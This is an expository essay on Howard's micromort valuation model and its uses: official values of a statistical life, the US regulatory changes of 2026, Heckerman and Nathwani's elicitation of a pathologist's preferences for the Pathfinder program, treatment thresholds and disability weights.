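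A chronic illness affects the price differently from an operation, because it shortens the future without making death imminent. If an illness doubles the base-case man's chance of dying in every year without changing his income or preferences, Howard's equations lower his price from $2.43 to about $1.44 per micromort. The price falls partly because he has about 8 percent less to lose by dying at once, but mostly because an extra dollar a year does him over 40 percent more good, since Howard's formula treats a short life much like a poor one.

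That last assumption is open to doubt. A sick person may need money for care, but may also be unable to enjoy travel or most other things money buys. The price goes up if illness makes money less useful, and we can't tell from theory alone whether sick people should pay more or less for safety than healthy ones.

The survey evidence does not show a fall like the one in Howard's model. *Age, Health and the Willingness to Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Krupnick, Alberini, Cropper and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey of 930 people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario. Physical health made no difference to what they would pay to lower their risk of death. Willingness to pay was steady up to age 70 and about 30 percent lower after that. However, a general survey reaches few people who are close to death, for whom the dead-anyway effect should be largest.

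### From personal prices to official ones

Governments use the value of a statistical life, which looks like Howard's figure but has a different meaning. The US Environmental Protection Agency explains it by imagining 100,000 people who would each pay an average of $100 to lower their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, or $10 per micromort, and one fewer of them would be expected to die. If everyone faces the same small risk, the value of a statistical life is the average of their small-risk values.

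The average price of a micromort can be far from any one person's price. Suppose two people value a micromort at $1 and $50, the extremes from Howard's classes, and a safety measure costs them $20 each and reduces each person's risk by one micromort. The total benefit is $51 and the total cost is $40, so the measure passes a cost-benefit test, even though one person paid $20 for something worth $1 to them.

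US agencies mostly value a statistical life at about $14 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; page effective March 2026) sets the value at $14.2 million, or $14.20 per micromort, for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. For the Department of Health and Human Services, *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives a central value of $14.1 million, with low and high estimates of $6.6 million and $21.5 million, so the price per micromort could be anything from $6.60 to $21.50.

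These values come from studies of what people will pay for small reductions in risk. The health department started with a review of such studies, which gave a midpoint of $9.0 million in 2013, and has since adjusted that figure for inflation and growth in real earnings. As Kearsley explains, the department assumes that the value rises in proportion to income. The value in Howard's table also rises in proportion to income, but only because he assumed that risk tolerance grows with consumption.

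American consumer prices have nearly quadrupled since 1980, so the base-case man's $2.43 would be roughly $9.50 today. It is a little surprising that the value for one hypothetical man is so close to a figure based on large numbers of workers and survey respondents, though it would not be as close if his risk tolerance were $9,000.

British officials use the term "value of a prevented fatality", which the Regulatory Policy Committee's *How should government choose between different life-saving policy options* (2025) describes as an estimate of the value to society of a small change in the probability of a death. In its road statistics for 2012, the Department for Transport put the average value of preventing a fatal casualty at £1,703,822, or £1.70 per micromort. That was about $2.70 at that year's exchange rate, less than a third of the $9.10 that the American transport department used for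 2012.

Britain's figures have risen since then. RSSB's *Risk and Safety Intelligence Updates* records a new value for the rail industry in 2025–26, for members to use when weighing the costs of safety measures. The Regulatory Policy Committee reports that the health department now values a quality-adjusted life-year, a year of life weighted by the quality of health in it, at £70,000. As a rough check, that comes to £2.8 million for someone with 40 healthy years ahead, or £2.80 per micromort, before discounting years far in the future. The official price of a micromort still seems much lower in Britain than in the United States.

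### The American changes of 2026

In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing two air pollutants, ozone and fine particles. It had been using about $11.7 million per statistical life, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). The agency announced the change in its economic analysis of a gas turbine rule (EPA, 2026). It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public "a false sense of precision", and said it would report only the quantities of pollution until it had enough confidence in its models.

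Most of the agency's reasons concern the number of deaths, not the price of a risk. It doubted, for example, that a ton of pollution does the same harm everywhere, and that the effects of dirty air continue in a straight line down to low concentrations. In Howard's terms, it was unsure how many micromorts the pollution imposes. It listed the valuation of deaths as only one of many uncertainties.

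The resulting analysis gives a dollar value for the savings but not for the health effects. The EPA estimated that the turbine rule would save between $34 million and $87 million by 2032, at a discount rate of 3 percent. It expected emissions of nitrogen oxides, which help to form both pollutants, to be 41 to 88 tons higher in 2027 and 15 to 296 tons lower in 2032. These changes are in tons, so they can't be added to or subtracted from the savings. The Regulatory Review's *Valuing and Devaluing Regulatory Benefits* (2026) describes the agency as in effect giving these health benefits no monetary value.

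Critics objected that uncertainty about a benefit is a reason to report a range. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* points out that the agency was attacking peer-reviewed methods it had used for decades. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped develop the government's way of valuing health risks, told Planet Detroit that a zero value for expected lives saved was "unprecedented". A decision that compares only dollar amounts will treat lives as worth nothing, even though the EPA had not said that they are.

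A second agency, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), changed the value itself. In 2024 it adopted guidance that counted a child's death at twice the value of an adult's. CPSC (2026) withdrew the guidance in a notice of 24 February 2026, citing weak evidence, the risk of lawsuits and the appearance of inflating benefits to support the rules it wanted. In a press release, CPSC (2026) called the old method "double-counting the lives of children". Howard's model offers little help here, because a small child can't answer questions about money and risk, so somebody else has to choose the number.

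### Setting a price for other people

Howard would have disliked both the old and the new practice, since in each officials price other people's lives. He allowed one exception to his rule against this, "the value of a friend", a calculation in his longer report of how much someone should spend to protect a person they care about. He thought this ethical only for removing risks, so one may buy a friend a white pill but may not accept a black one on the friend's behalf.

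J. H. Wiggins, a consultant at the symposium, objected that everyone does "Black Pill things all the time", since all of society imposes serious risks on others. In the paper, Howard answered with a system of consent and liability. Manufacturers would print on each product the small-risk value they had used in designing it, and buy insurance that paid that amount if the design killed someone. Buyers could then choose between a cheap car designed using a value of $1 million and an expensive one designed using a higher value.

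For risks that people do not choose, Howard wanted courts to multiply the probability of death by the small-risk value of the person at risk. Courts would ignore trifling amounts. For larger amounts, up to about $10 or a thousandth of the average annual income, the activity could go ahead if the operator insured the person's life at that value. Above that limit, the person could have the activity stopped. For the base-case man, $10 corresponds to about four micromorts, so he could block a great deal of ordinary industry.

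A company that wanted to build a dangerous plant would have to buy consent in advance. Howard suggested that it might pay each resident of several areas $10 for an option to impose 100 micromorts a year on them for $100 a year, then build where enough people agreed. A resident who refused to sell could not block the plant, because the company could build elsewhere. But the company would look for cheap consent, and in Howard's table a person who consumes half as much has half the price per micromort. His market would tend to put dangerous plants near poor people. Howard thought this efficient, and fair because the residents had agreed. Under a single national value, a micromort would at least have the same price in poor districts as in rich ones.

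Policy analysts first reply that they are not pricing anybody's life. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff writes that many people find cost-benefit analysis of safety "astonishingly cold and heartless" because it seems to put a price on lives, and that its defenders deny that it does. The EPA also denies this in its definition, which concerns small changes in risk rather than what anyone would pay to prevent a particular person's certain death. This reply corrects a common misunderstanding but doesn't address the objection from Howard, who accepted prices for small risks but didn't want officials to choose them.

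Their stronger reply is that a public agency can't avoid choosing a value for safety. A county that spends $1 million on cleaner wells but refuses to spend $2 million has put a lower and an upper limit on the value of its residents' safety, whether or not anyone calculates them. Howard, Owen and Matheson themselves showed in 1978 that using one value across all such decisions prevents more deaths for the same money. An agency has no practical way to buy consent from each of the millions of people who share the same air, and people can challenge a published average in ways they can't challenge an unstated value.

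The EPA's decision gives some support to both sides. As Howard had feared, officials reduced the weight of other people's lives in a calculation, but they did it by declining to state a price.

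## Turning minor and major outcomes into probabilities of death

A person who has a price for a micromort can measure minor harms in money and grave harms in risks of death, then put both on one scale. In the late 1980s David Heckerman, then studying medicine and computer science at Stanford, used this procedure to record the preferences of Bharat Nathwani, a pathologist at the University of Southern California. Nathwani supplied the medical knowledge for Pathfinder, a computer program that helped pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. To judge the program's mistakes, Heckerman needed to know how bad each one would be for a patient, from an unnecessary course of antibiotics to an untreated cancer.

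Heckerman first found Nathwani's price for a micromort. For each minor outcome, he asked how much Nathwani would pay to avoid it and divided that amount by the price of a micromort. For major outcomes, he instead asked what risk of immediate, painless death Nathwani would accept to avoid them. Both methods express an outcome as a probability of death, so Heckerman could add and compare the results.

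### Nathwani's price for a micromort

Howard's model calculates the price from a person's consumption, preferences, life expectancy and interest rate. In 1989, Howard suggested that doctors who want a quicker method read an approximate value from standard curves, using the patient's sex, age and economic situation. Heckerman instead asked Nathwani to state a value directly. Heckerman (1991) reports in *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* that Nathwani did not find this hard, and that Howard had noticed other people could do it too.

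Heckerman asked how much Nathwani would pay to avoid various chances of death, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 1,000. Dividing each payment by the risk avoided gives a value of life. The median was $20 million in 1988 dollars, or $20 per micromort. That is roughly $55 in today's money, about four times the price American agencies use.

At $20 per micromort, Nathwani should pay $20,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 risk and $1 million to avoid a 1-in-20 risk. Heckerman and Nathwani report that his answers matched a constant price per micromort to within a factor of two.

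Nearly all the risks in these questions were too large for the purpose. Howard's safety region, where the price per unit of risk is constant, ends at about 1 in 1,000, and the price should no longer be constant above that. The simplified man in Howard's model, who knows how long he will live, would pay about $93,000 to remove a 1-in-20 risk, compared with the $147,000 implied by his small-risk value. For Jack, the young professor in Smith and Keeney, their formula gives about $234,000 for a 1-in-20 risk at age 40, compared with $322,000 at a constant price.

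A perfectly consistent person's answers could therefore vary by a factor of about 1.5 over this range. Nathwani's answers varied by a factor of two, which doesn't suggest carelessness but isn't good evidence for a constant price either. His median may also be slightly too low. If Heckerman had asked the simplified man about risks of 1 in 20, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000, the man's median answer would have been about 9 percent below his true small-risk value.

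Nathwani's price also differed between studies. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 2013), first presented at a workshop in 1988, reports a median of $10 million, or $10 per micromort, from questions about the same range of risks. It seems safest to treat the $20 as correct to within a factor of about two.

The smallest risk in the questions was 200 times the 5 micromorts that Heckerman later assigned to a course of antibiotics. He relied on Howard's theory rather than Nathwani's answers to extend the price to risks that small.

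### Minor outcomes

Suppose Nathwani would pay $100 to avoid taking antibiotics for two weeks. At $20 per micromort, he would also pay $100 to avoid a 5-in-a-million chance of death. The two harms are therefore equally bad for him, and the death-equivalent of the antibiotics is

$100 / $20 = 5 micromorts.

He never has to imagine a 5-in-a-million chance of death, or decide whether he would accept that risk to avoid taking some tablets. Using money also avoids the problem that some people refuse to accept any risk of death over a minor complaint.

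Converting the $100 into a probability of death requires knowing how much the person values a micromort. In Howard's classes, some people valued a micromort at $1 and others at $50. If one person from each group would pay $100 to avoid the antibiotics, the death-equivalent is 100 micromorts for the first and 2 for the second. The second person minds the tablets much less in comparison with dying, though they may dislike taking them just as much.

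Dividing by the price of a micromort also removes some of the effect of wealth. A person with twice Nathwani's income might pay $200 to avoid the antibiotics and $40 to avoid a micromort, which again gives 5 micromorts. Adding up dollars instead would count the richer person's discomfort twice as much.

In the 1988 study, Heckerman used a small harm of this kind to adjust a larger one. Sinus hyperplasia is a benign condition of the lymph nodes, and cat-scratch disease is an infection that antibiotics cure. If a pathologist mistakes sinus hyperplasia for cat-scratch disease, the only effect is that the patient takes several weeks of unnecessary antibiotics. Nathwani said he would pay $100 to avoid this. Heckerman converted the $100 to 10 micromorts, using the study's price, and subtracted them from the utility of having sinus hyperplasia and a correct diagnosis. Nathwani had already judged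 the disease, so he only had to judge the added harm of the antibiotics.

### Grave outcomes and the magic pill

For serious diseases, Heckerman used the standard gamble, in the form of a magic pill that either cures or kills. For example, he asked Nathwani to imagine having Hodgkin's disease that a doctor had mistaken for a harmless infection. He then asked for the highest risk of death at which Nathwani would still take the pill. An answer of 0.3 would give the misdiagnosed disease a death-equivalent of 0.3, or 300,000 micromorts.

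Heckerman's figures give a rough idea of how large such an answer might be. Patients who begin treatment for Hodgkin's disease immediately have a 90 percent chance of a cure. If a doctor misses the disease and the patient returns only when major symptoms appear, the chance is below 20 percent. Suppose, crudely, that a cure is as good as never having been ill and that failure is as bad as dying today. The death-equivalent is then 100,000 micromorts with a correct diagnosis and more than 800,000 with a missed one. A real patient's answers could be lower, because people who aren't cured may still have some good years, or higher, because the treatment is so unpleasant.

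These rough numbers also help with the choice between treating at once and waiting when the chance of Hodgkin's disease is 0.1 and the chance of mononucleosis is 0.9. If waiting costs a patient with Hodgkin's disease 700,000 micromorts, its expected cost is 70,000. Treating at once has an expected cost of 0.9 times the harm of needless chemotherapy and radiotherapy. The patient should therefore start treatment unless they would accept a risk of death above about 7.8 percent to escape needless therapy. (This assumes that waiting means doing nothing until major symptoms appear. If the doctor examines the patient again after a month, waiting costs far less and the patient should be more willing to wait.)

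In the 1988 study, Nathwani first ranked the diseases from least to most undesirable, assuming a correct diagnosis in each case, and then gave each a value. He changed the ranking considerably as he assigned the values, and halfway through exclaimed, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" The changes are encouraging if the questions helped him discover what he really preferred, but they also show that his first answers were not firm.

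Researchers still use similar questions. *Patient Perspectives of Quality Compared to Quantity of Life Regarding Orbital Exenteration* describes interviews about an operation in which surgeons remove the eye and the tissue around it. Participants chose between having the operation and living ten more years for certain, or taking a medicine that would let them live ten years without the operation but might kill them. The interviewer began with a 90 percent risk of death and lowered it by 10 points at a time until the participant could not decide. Each step is 100,000 micromorts, which is small enough to measure the loss of an eye but far too large to measure something as minor as a course of antibiotics.

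The risk that patients will accept for a benefit can also measure its value. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR-T Compared to Standard of Care as a First-Line Treatment* examines how people with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, regard a treatment that uses modified immune cells. It found that some patients would accept up to an 8 percent risk of death from treatment (80,000 micromorts) for two more years before a relapse, if the limits on their daily activities were minor. The figure covers only the patients who were willing to trade risk for benefit, while others mainly tried to keep their risk of death as low as possible.

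A third method infers the death-equivalent from choices between treatments with different risks. *Patient preferences for stroke prevention treatments in atrial fibrillation in Asia* reports a survey of 307 adults with an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. They would accept a 1-percentage-point rise in the risk of severe disability if their risk of death over three years fell by at least 0.36 percentage points. Under expected utility theory, this makes severe disability 0.36 times as bad as death, or equivalent to 360,000 micromorts.

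The same survey gives 0.18 for events that cause no disability. Few people would probably take a pill with an 18 percent risk of death to escape an event that would not disable them. Respondents may have compared the percentages in the survey without thinking about how much worse death would be. Asking about the magic pill makes that difference hard to overlook.

### Why the two routes agree

Measuring a small harm in money gives the same result as measuring it with the magic pill if the person maximises expected utility. Let U be the utility of good health, U_h the utility of some outcome *h*, and U₀ the utility of immediate death, all at the person's present wealth.

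Let p_h be the risk at which the person is indifferent between living with *h* and taking the pill. Then

U_h = (1 − p_h) × U + p_h × U₀

and so

p_h = (U − U_h) / (U − U₀).

The death-equivalent is the utility lost to *h*, as a fraction of the utility lost by dying.

Now suppose that the person would pay at most *m* dollars to avoid *h*. Let λ (lambda) be the utility that a healthy person loses by giving up one dollar. If *m* is small, paying it reduces utility by λm. The person is then healthy but slightly poorer, and just as well off as with *h*:

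U − λm = U_h, so that λm = U − U_h.

As in Howard's model, the small-risk value of life, *v*, is the utility lost by dying divided by the utility of a dollar:

v = (U − U₀) / λ.

Dividing the payment by the small-risk value gives

m/v = (U − U_h) / (U − U₀) = p_h,

which is the answer to the magic pill question. The utility of a dollar cancels out, so Heckerman didn't need to know it. For the antibiotics, $100 divided by $20 million is 0.000005, or 5 micromorts.

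People can also use the equation to check the price they put on a micromort. Suppose someone would pay $10,000 to avoid a day of severe pain, and would accept a 1-in-2,000 risk of death to avoid the same day. The risk is 500 micromorts, so their price should be $20 per micromort. If they gave a very different price when asked directly, they should reconsider at least one of their three answers.

### Large payments

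The proof assumes that every dollar costs the same utility, which is false for large sums.

Part of the argument is correct. Someone who would take a pill with a risk p_h of death to escape *h* regards *h* as exactly as bad as that risk. They should therefore pay the same amount to avoid either one, however large p_h is. This amount is Howard's white pill price for the risk p_h. The mistake is to divide it by a price that applies only to small risks.

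The table shows the size of the error for the simplified man, whose small-risk price is $2.94 per micromort.

| Most he would pay to avoid the outcome | Result of dividing by $2.94 | True death-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| $294 | 100 micromorts | 100 micromorts |
| $2,905 | 987 | 1,000 |
| $26,100 | 8,900 | 10,000 |
| $64,700 | 22,000 | 30,000 |
| $143,000 | 48,000 | 100,000 |
| $291,000 | 99,000 | 500,000 |
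| $363,000 | 123,000 | 1,000,000 (certain death) |

Dividing by the price of a micromort understates grave outcomes, because the man can't pay more than he has. Even his own certain death comes out at only 123,000 micromorts, when it should be 1,000,000. For outcomes of up to about 1,000 micromorts, the error is under 2 percent, much smaller than the uncertainty in Nathwani's price.

### Money in sickness and in health

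The proof also uses a single value of λ, the utility of a dollar to a healthy person. This is correct when someone pays to avoid an illness altogether, because they will be healthy after paying. It may be wrong when a sick person pays to avoid an additional harm and remains sick.

A patient with a long illness might be willing to pay $100 to avoid antibiotics. If the illness has halved the good that each dollar does, the patient loses only half as much utility by giving up $100 as they would in health. Avoiding the antibiotics is then worth 2.5 micromorts on the healthy person's scale, not 5. If the patient needs money for care and each dollar does twice as much good, avoiding them is worth 10 micromorts.

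Nathwani's $20 was his price when healthy. Heckerman and Nathwani note this in a footnote and use the same price as an approximation for when he is ill. They had little choice, because he was not ill and would have had to imagine both the disease and its effect on his spending.

No simple rule can adjust the money value of a life for illness. *Health Risk and the Value of Life* explains that a person who has just learned they have cancer has less life left to lose, which lowers the value, but also has a reason to spend their savings sooner, which raises it.

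Some survey evidence suggests that health affects these payments. DeShazo and Cameron (2024), in *The Effect of Health Status on Willingness to Pay*, found that people wanted programmes against a particular illness more if they had a history of it or thought they were at higher risk. People who have had an illness may simply have a better idea of how bad it is, so this need not mean that a dollar is worth less to them.

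An error in λ affects only the outcomes that Heckerman measured in money. The magic pill question doesn't involve money, so an answer of 300,000 micromorts for a grave disease doesn't depend on λ. If λ is wrong by a factor of two, a grave disease with needless antibiotics might come to 300,010 micromorts instead of 300,005. The error matters much more when a patient must weigh the antibiotics against a small chance of the disease.

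### Numbers too large to have a price

Multiplying the price of one micromort does not reliably give the price of a large risk. At $20 per micromort, a 30 percent risk of death, or 300,000 micromorts, comes to $6 million. Nathwani might not have $6 million, and he might refuse that sum in exchange for taking the risk. The simplified man would pay about $241,000 to remove such a risk, which is about 82,000 times his price for one micromort rather than 300,000 times, and no payment would persuade him to accept it.

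The number is still a valid measure of utility because the patient gave it as a probability, and expected utility is proportional to probability. Adding a 20 percent chance of death to an otherwise healthy future reduces expected utility twice as much as adding a 10 percent chance. Utility is not proportional to money in this way, since a second million dollars is usually worth less than the first.

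A death-equivalent too large to convert simply into a price can still be used to price a small chance of the illness. For example, a 1-in-1,000 chance of an illness with a death-equivalent of 300,000 micromorts is as bad as 300 micromorts. This is well inside the safety region, so Nathwani should pay about $6,000 to remove that chance.

Heckerman could therefore average grave and minor outcomes without putting a dollar value on the grave ones. In the 1988 study, patients with a lymph-node biopsy faced an average loss of 205,804 micromorts, even with the best available diagnosis. By Nathwani's preferences, their illnesses were on average as bad for them as a 0.2 chance of immediate death. This doesn't mean that any of them would pay $2 million for a cure.

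Smith and Keeney give an example that mixes money, health and risk of death. Jack, aged 30, has injured his knee. Without surgery, occasional pain and the loss of sports such as running and skiing will reduce the quality of his health by 1.5 percent for the rest of his life. In their model, this is equivalent to a 1.5 percent risk of immediate death, or 15,000 micromorts.

Surgery has a 15 percent chance of failing and leaving him with a permanent 2 percent loss of health, which adds 3,000 micromorts. The risk of dying in surgery adds 100. During recovery he will lose 5 percent of one year's health, equivalent to about 1,125 micromorts. He must also pay $15,000 and lose $5,000 in salary, which comes to about 2,420 micromorts at his price of $8.26 per micromort. The total is about 6,650 micromorts, less than half the total for leaving the knee alone, so he should have the operation.

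Smith and Keeney did this calculation in dollars and found a net benefit of about $69,000. Valuing every micromort at $8.26 can't change which option is better. But 15,000 micromorts is outside the safety region, so the dollar figure is a score that may differ somewhat from what Jack would pay. The scores from their full model differed from this approximation by less than a thousandth of a healthy year. Surgery is so much better for Jack that small departures from a constant price per micromort don't affect the choice.

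### Deciding whether to treat for syphilis

A patient with a 1-in-1,000 chance of syphilis should take antibiotics if they do less harm than 0.001 × L, where *L* is the additional harm of leaving a real case untreated instead of treating it. If the tablets are as bad as 5 micromorts, the condition becomes

0.001 × L > 5, or L > 5,000 micromorts.

The patient only needs to know whether *L* is above 5,000 micromorts. To find out, they can imagine having syphilis that no doctor will ever treat, and a pill that would make them as well as prompt treatment would but kills 1 in 200 of the people who take it. If they would take the pill, *L* is above 5,000 micromorts and they should take the antibiotics. Most people can answer this more easily than they can say whether untreated syphilis is a thousand times as bad as two weeks of tablets.

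Other drawbacks of treatment are easy to add. Suppose the prescription costs $40 and carries a 3-in-a-million risk of a fatal allergic reaction. These add 2 and 3 micromorts, bringing the total for treatment to 10, so *L* must now be above 10,000.

Treatment may also fail. Doctors use threshold models to decide how likely a disease must be before treatment is worthwhile, and *The threshold model revisited* includes both the share of the harm that treatment prevents and the patient's own view of how bad the treatment is compared with the disease. With *q* for the chance of disease, *r* for the share of harm prevented and *a* for the harm of treatment, the patient should accept treatment when

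q × r × L > a.

If antibiotics prevented only 90 percent of the harm, the original threshold would rise from 5,000 micromorts to about 5,600. Death-equivalents show how the patient compares *a* with *L*, which medical evidence alone cannot show.

The uncertainty in Nathwani's price moves the threshold much further. At $10 per micromort, the tablets would be worth 10 micromorts and the threshold would be 10,000. At $40, it would be 2,500. A patient whose *L* lies between these values needs a better estimate of their own price. But for a patient who would accept a 5 percent risk of death to escape untreated syphilis, *L* is 50,000 micromorts, and the antibiotics are worth taking at any price above $2 per micromort.

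## Disability, combined risks and dangerous operations

Many accidents and operations leave people alive but blind, paralysed or in constant pain. Heckerman found the death-equivalents of serious diseases by asking Nathwani directly. Howard had proposed another method for lasting disabilities in his 1984 paper, *On Fates Comparable to Death*. He asked how long a healthy life would be as good as a whole life with the disability, and used his model of money and risk to convert the answer into a price. The extended model can also price an activity that could cause several kinds of injury, and find the largest risk of death that a disabled person should accept for a cure.

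### A weight for each disability

Howard asks a person to compare living out their remaining years with a disability to living for a shorter time in the health they now expect. The person names the fraction of those years, *f*, at which the two lives are equally good. Someone who considers 12 more years with sight as good as 40 years without it gives blindness a weight of 0.3, the figure Howard uses in his example.

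Health economists now call this kind of question the time trade-off. *Drop Dead* (Sampson, Parkin and Devlin, 2020) traces it to a 1970 paper by Fanshel and Bush, which Howard cites. Howard put the answer into a model that also included money and risks of death.

In that model, *f* multiplies length of life. Ten healthy years followed by 20 blind ones count as 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 16 years. If a person spends the whole of their remaining life disabled, its worth becomes

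w = c × (f × l/L)^η

which is f^η times what it would have been in good health. With Howard's η of 2, a weight of 0.5 cuts the worth of a life to a quarter. Howard assumes at first that the disability changes neither income nor the length of life.

Now suppose that someone offers a healthy person *x* dollars to swallow a pill that disables them with probability *p*. Write g_f(c) for the average of exp(−w/ρ) when the person is disabled at level *f*. It equals g(c) when *f* is 1, and 1 when *f* is 0, which is death. The person is indifferent to the pill when

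g(c) = (1 − p) × g(c + ζx) + p × g_f(c + ζx)

so that

p = [g(c) − g(c + ζx)] / [g_f(c + ζx) − g(c + ζx)]

As the payment and the risk shrink, their ratio settles down to

x/p → [g_f(c) − g(c)] / (ζm)

One millionth of this is the price of a microdisability, a one-in-a-million chance of that disability. The price of a micromort has the same form, with 1 in place of g_f(c). Dividing one price by the other cancels ζm, the utility of a dollar, and leaves the death-equivalent of the disability:

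D(f) = [g_f(c) − g(c)] / [1 − g(c)]

The table gives Howard's prices for his base-case man. The last column divides each price by his $2.43 for a micromort, before rounding.

| Weight *f* | Price of a microdisability | Death-equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $0.09 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | $0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | $0.38 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 | $0.62 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | $0.93 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | $1.30 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | $1.70 | 0.70 |
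| 0.2 | $2.06 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | $2.33 | 0.96 |
| 0 (death) | $2.43 | 1 |

The death-equivalent of a disability can differ from the fraction of life the man would give up to avoid it. He would give up a tenth of his remaining years to avoid a disability with a weight of 0.9, but would accept only about a 4 percent risk of death to avoid it. Life with that disability keeps 81 percent of its worth, and losing the other 19 percent barely lowers his utility because his utility curve is nearly flat at that level. At a weight of 0.2, only 4 percent of the worth remains, so death would be little worse for him than living with the disability.

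The exponent η barely affects the price of a micromort, but it strongly affects the death-equivalent of a disability. For the simplified man with a fixed lifespan, the death-equivalent at a weight of 0.5 is 0.16 if η is 1, 0.41 if it is 2 and 0.65 if it is 3. Two people can therefore give the same answer about years and still differ widely over how a disability compares with death. Before relying on one of these prices, it is worth answering the magic pill question too, to see whether the results agree.

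### Payment for certain disability

The base-case man would not accept any sum of money for certain death, but he would accept a finite sum for any disability in the table, even if it were certain. For a disability with a weight of 0.5, he would need four times his present consumption, which is an extra $60,000 a year or a single payment of $1.09 million. At a weight of 0.7, doubling his consumption would be about enough. At 0.1, the weight Howard uses to illustrate total paralysis, he would need an extra $1.98 million a year.

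He would pay much less to avoid the same fates. The most he could give up and be no worse off than if he were disabled is

x = (c/ζ) × (1 − f^η)

which comes to $272,000 at a weight of 0.5, a quarter of what he would demand to accept the disability. For risks inside the safety region the two prices agree, just as they do for death.

Smith and Keeney get a very different answer for large payments. They multiply the utility of each year's spending by an index of health in that year, so a sick person benefits less from the same spending. Jack, their young professor, has an expected 44.15 years of healthy life, and his limited wealth is as bad for him as losing about two of them. Unlimited money could make up for only those two years, so no payment could compensate him for a certain, permanent loss of more than about 4.5 percent of his health.

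Both results are hard to believe at their extremes. It is hard to see how $2 million a year could give a totally paralysed man a life as good as his old one, but many people would probably accept a permanently stiff knee for $50 million. The disagreement matters for compensation after an injury, but much less for decisions about small risks, where the payments are too small to make anyone rich.

### Several dangers at once

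A chain saw can kill its user or cut off a leg or a finger. As long as the total risk stays inside the safety region, Howard multiplies the chance of each outcome by its price and adds the results. In his example, an activity has a 1,000-in-a-million chance of causing some lasting harm.

| Outcome | Chances in a million | Payment required | Equivalent in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 50 | $121.50 | 50 |
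| Weight of 0.3, perhaps a lost leg | 250 | $424.00 | 174 |
| Weight of 0.9, perhaps a lost finger | 700 | $60.90 | 25 |
| Total | 1,000 | $606.40 | 249 |

The base-case man should therefore want about $606 to take part. Howard also solved the full equation for the combined hazard and got the same figure.

Five percent of these accidents are fatal, but deaths account for 20 percent of the accidents' cost and lost legs for 70 percent. Popular lists that rank activities by micromorts alone would put this one at 50 micromorts, the same as an activity that kills as often but never injures anybody, although for him the second activity is only a fifth as bad.

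Disability usually reduces income too, so Howard cut the man's consumption by the same factor *f*. When *f* is 0.5, the man's life with the disability is worth only an eighth as much as his healthy life, and the price of a microdisability rises from $0.93 to $1.48. The same change would raise the total in the chain-saw example from $606 to roughly $760. Someone with good disability insurance can use the lower figures.

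Howard applied this approach to medicine in his 1989 case of the woman considering an arteriogram, who had a suspected malformation in which arteries and veins connect abnormally. He values each risk by what the patient would pay to avoid it.

### An operation that cures or kills

Suppose a man is already disabled at level *f*, and surgeons offer him a free operation that will either restore full health or kill him. This choice is equivalent to the magic pill, so the highest risk of death he should accept is the death-equivalent D(f), in the last column of the table of weights. At a weight of 0.5 it is 0.927/2.431, or 0.38, and at 0.7 it is 0.383/2.431, or 0.16. Both risks are far outside the safety region, so the separate prices no longer apply, but their ratio still holds because the choice involves no money.

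The limits for mild disabilities are close to the risks of real surgery. *What Are My Chances* (O'Brien, 1986) describes a patient with heart disease deciding whether to have a coronary bypass to relieve his pain. At the time, about 1 in 30 such patients died within thirty days of the operation. A man with Howard's base-case preferences who gave his pain a weight of 0.9 could tolerate a risk of 0.036, or about 1 in 28, so he should accept, but only by a narrow margin. If he gave it a weight of 0.95, he should refuse.

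Few operations are certain to cure everyone who survives them. If a proportion *s* of the survivors are cured and the rest stay as they were, the highest acceptable risk becomes

p = s × D / [1 − (1 − s) × D]

where *D* is the death-equivalent of the disability. With a weight of 0.5 and a cure rate of 80 percent among survivors, the limit falls from 0.38 to 0.33. It falls by less than a fifth because a man who survives uncured still has a life that he values less than a healthy one, so his death would have cost him less.

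A fee also lowers the highest risk of death a patient should accept, especially if the disability is mild. An operation that costs $100,000 would leave the base-case man with about $14,500 a year instead of $20,000. Being healthy on that income is about as good as having $20,000 and a disability with a weight of 0.85, so above that weight he should refuse even a perfectly safe operation. At a weight of 0.7, the fee lowers the limit from 0.16 to 0.10, and at 0.3 it lowers it only from 0.70 to about 0.68. If the disability has also reduced his income and a cure would restore it, he should accept more risk. For a free operation at a weight of 0.5, the limit rises from 0.38 to 0.61.

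Howard's equations also give disabled people a lower price for a micromort. At a weight of 0.5, the disabled man's price is $0.64, about a quarter of the healthy man's. As with chronic illness, most of the drop comes from the doubtful assumption that living in poor health is much like living with little money, so a disabled person should state their own price instead of taking it from Howard's figures.

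### States judged worse than death

Howard's weights run from 1 to 0. He acknowledged that many people consider some states, such as total paralysis, worse than death, but he argued that these states don't need negative weights. His ethical premise was that each person has the right to decide about their own life, so someone who found a state unbearable could end it by suicide and therefore weight it as zero.

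His formula also fails for negative weights. With η equal to 2, squaring a weight of −0.5 gives +0.25, so a state worse than death would score as highly as a tolerable disability. Smith and Keeney exclude negative values of their health index for a similar practical reason, since a person with a negative index would prefer less money to more.

Howard's argument holds for a person who can leave an unbearable state immediately, painlessly and without harm to anyone else. For that person, entering the state would be no worse than dying. But many people have religious objections to suicide, or families whom it would devastate, and for them the option is less valuable than Howard supposes. The option is also unavailable in many of the states that people fear most. A totally paralysed person can't act without help, and whether anyone may help depends on the law.

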